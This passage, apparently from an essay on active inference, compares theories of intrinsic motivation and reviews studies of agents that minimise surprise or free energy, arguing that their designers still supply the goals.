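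The theories make different predictions about the snack lotteries. If a student likes six snacks equally, average surprisal gives no reason to prefer a lottery with four snacks to a lottery with one, but divergence does. Maximum occupancy also favours the four if it counts the variety of states. Empowerment favours neither, because the snack is drawn at random and the larger lottery gives the student no more control over the result. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference for larger lotteries as "keeping options open", but the student can't choose among the snacks in a lottery. An experiment that let people choose between a larger lottery and a larger menu could separate a preference for more possible outcomes from a preference for more options.

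### What the designers put in

Agents built on active inference can do more than these small examples suggest, but their designers usually choose their goals. Scholz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how its movements would turn out in different surroundings. The network used only its prediction errors to learn how the look of a place relates to the way actions work there. The agent could then steer round obstacles to a target, and after training in a handful of environments it did about as well in new ones with different layouts. This is evidence that an agent can learn about its world by minimising an approximation of free energy. But the researchers supplied the target, and they say they studied only how an agent can reach a goal it already has, not how people select goals.

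*Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated robots explored while learning to connect actions with language. The researchers trained ten robots on 60 of 180 possible commands and tested them on the other 120. They also varied how much curiosity they included in expected free energy. Some robots had none, some were curious about vision, touch and the position of their bodies, and some were also curious about a voice that gave them feedback. Because the goals in the tests came from the commands, the experiment can show what curiosity contributes to learning, but not where a robot without commands would get its goals.

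Even the agent that Berseth and colleagues built without a task reward depends on choices of this kind. They point out that its behaviour changes with what it can observe, because an agent can't be surprised by something it doesn't sense. Its behaviour also depends on its starting model. When they filled that model with pictures of a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks towards a checkerboard, which doesn't help win the game. The expectation acted as a goal, as it did for the simulated agent that Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel made to follow a chaotic loop.

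Designers who want a particular result often make low surprise a small part of the reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a low-surprise reward to the main reward of an agent that managed energy use in a simulation. The best weight for the added reward was about 0.12, compared with 1 for the main reward. Energy use was steadier throughout training with both rewards than with the main reward alone. Berseth and colleagues also found that adding their low-surprise reward to a task reward could speed up learning. They suggest that this happens when the task involves avoiding unpredictable events such as falling over.
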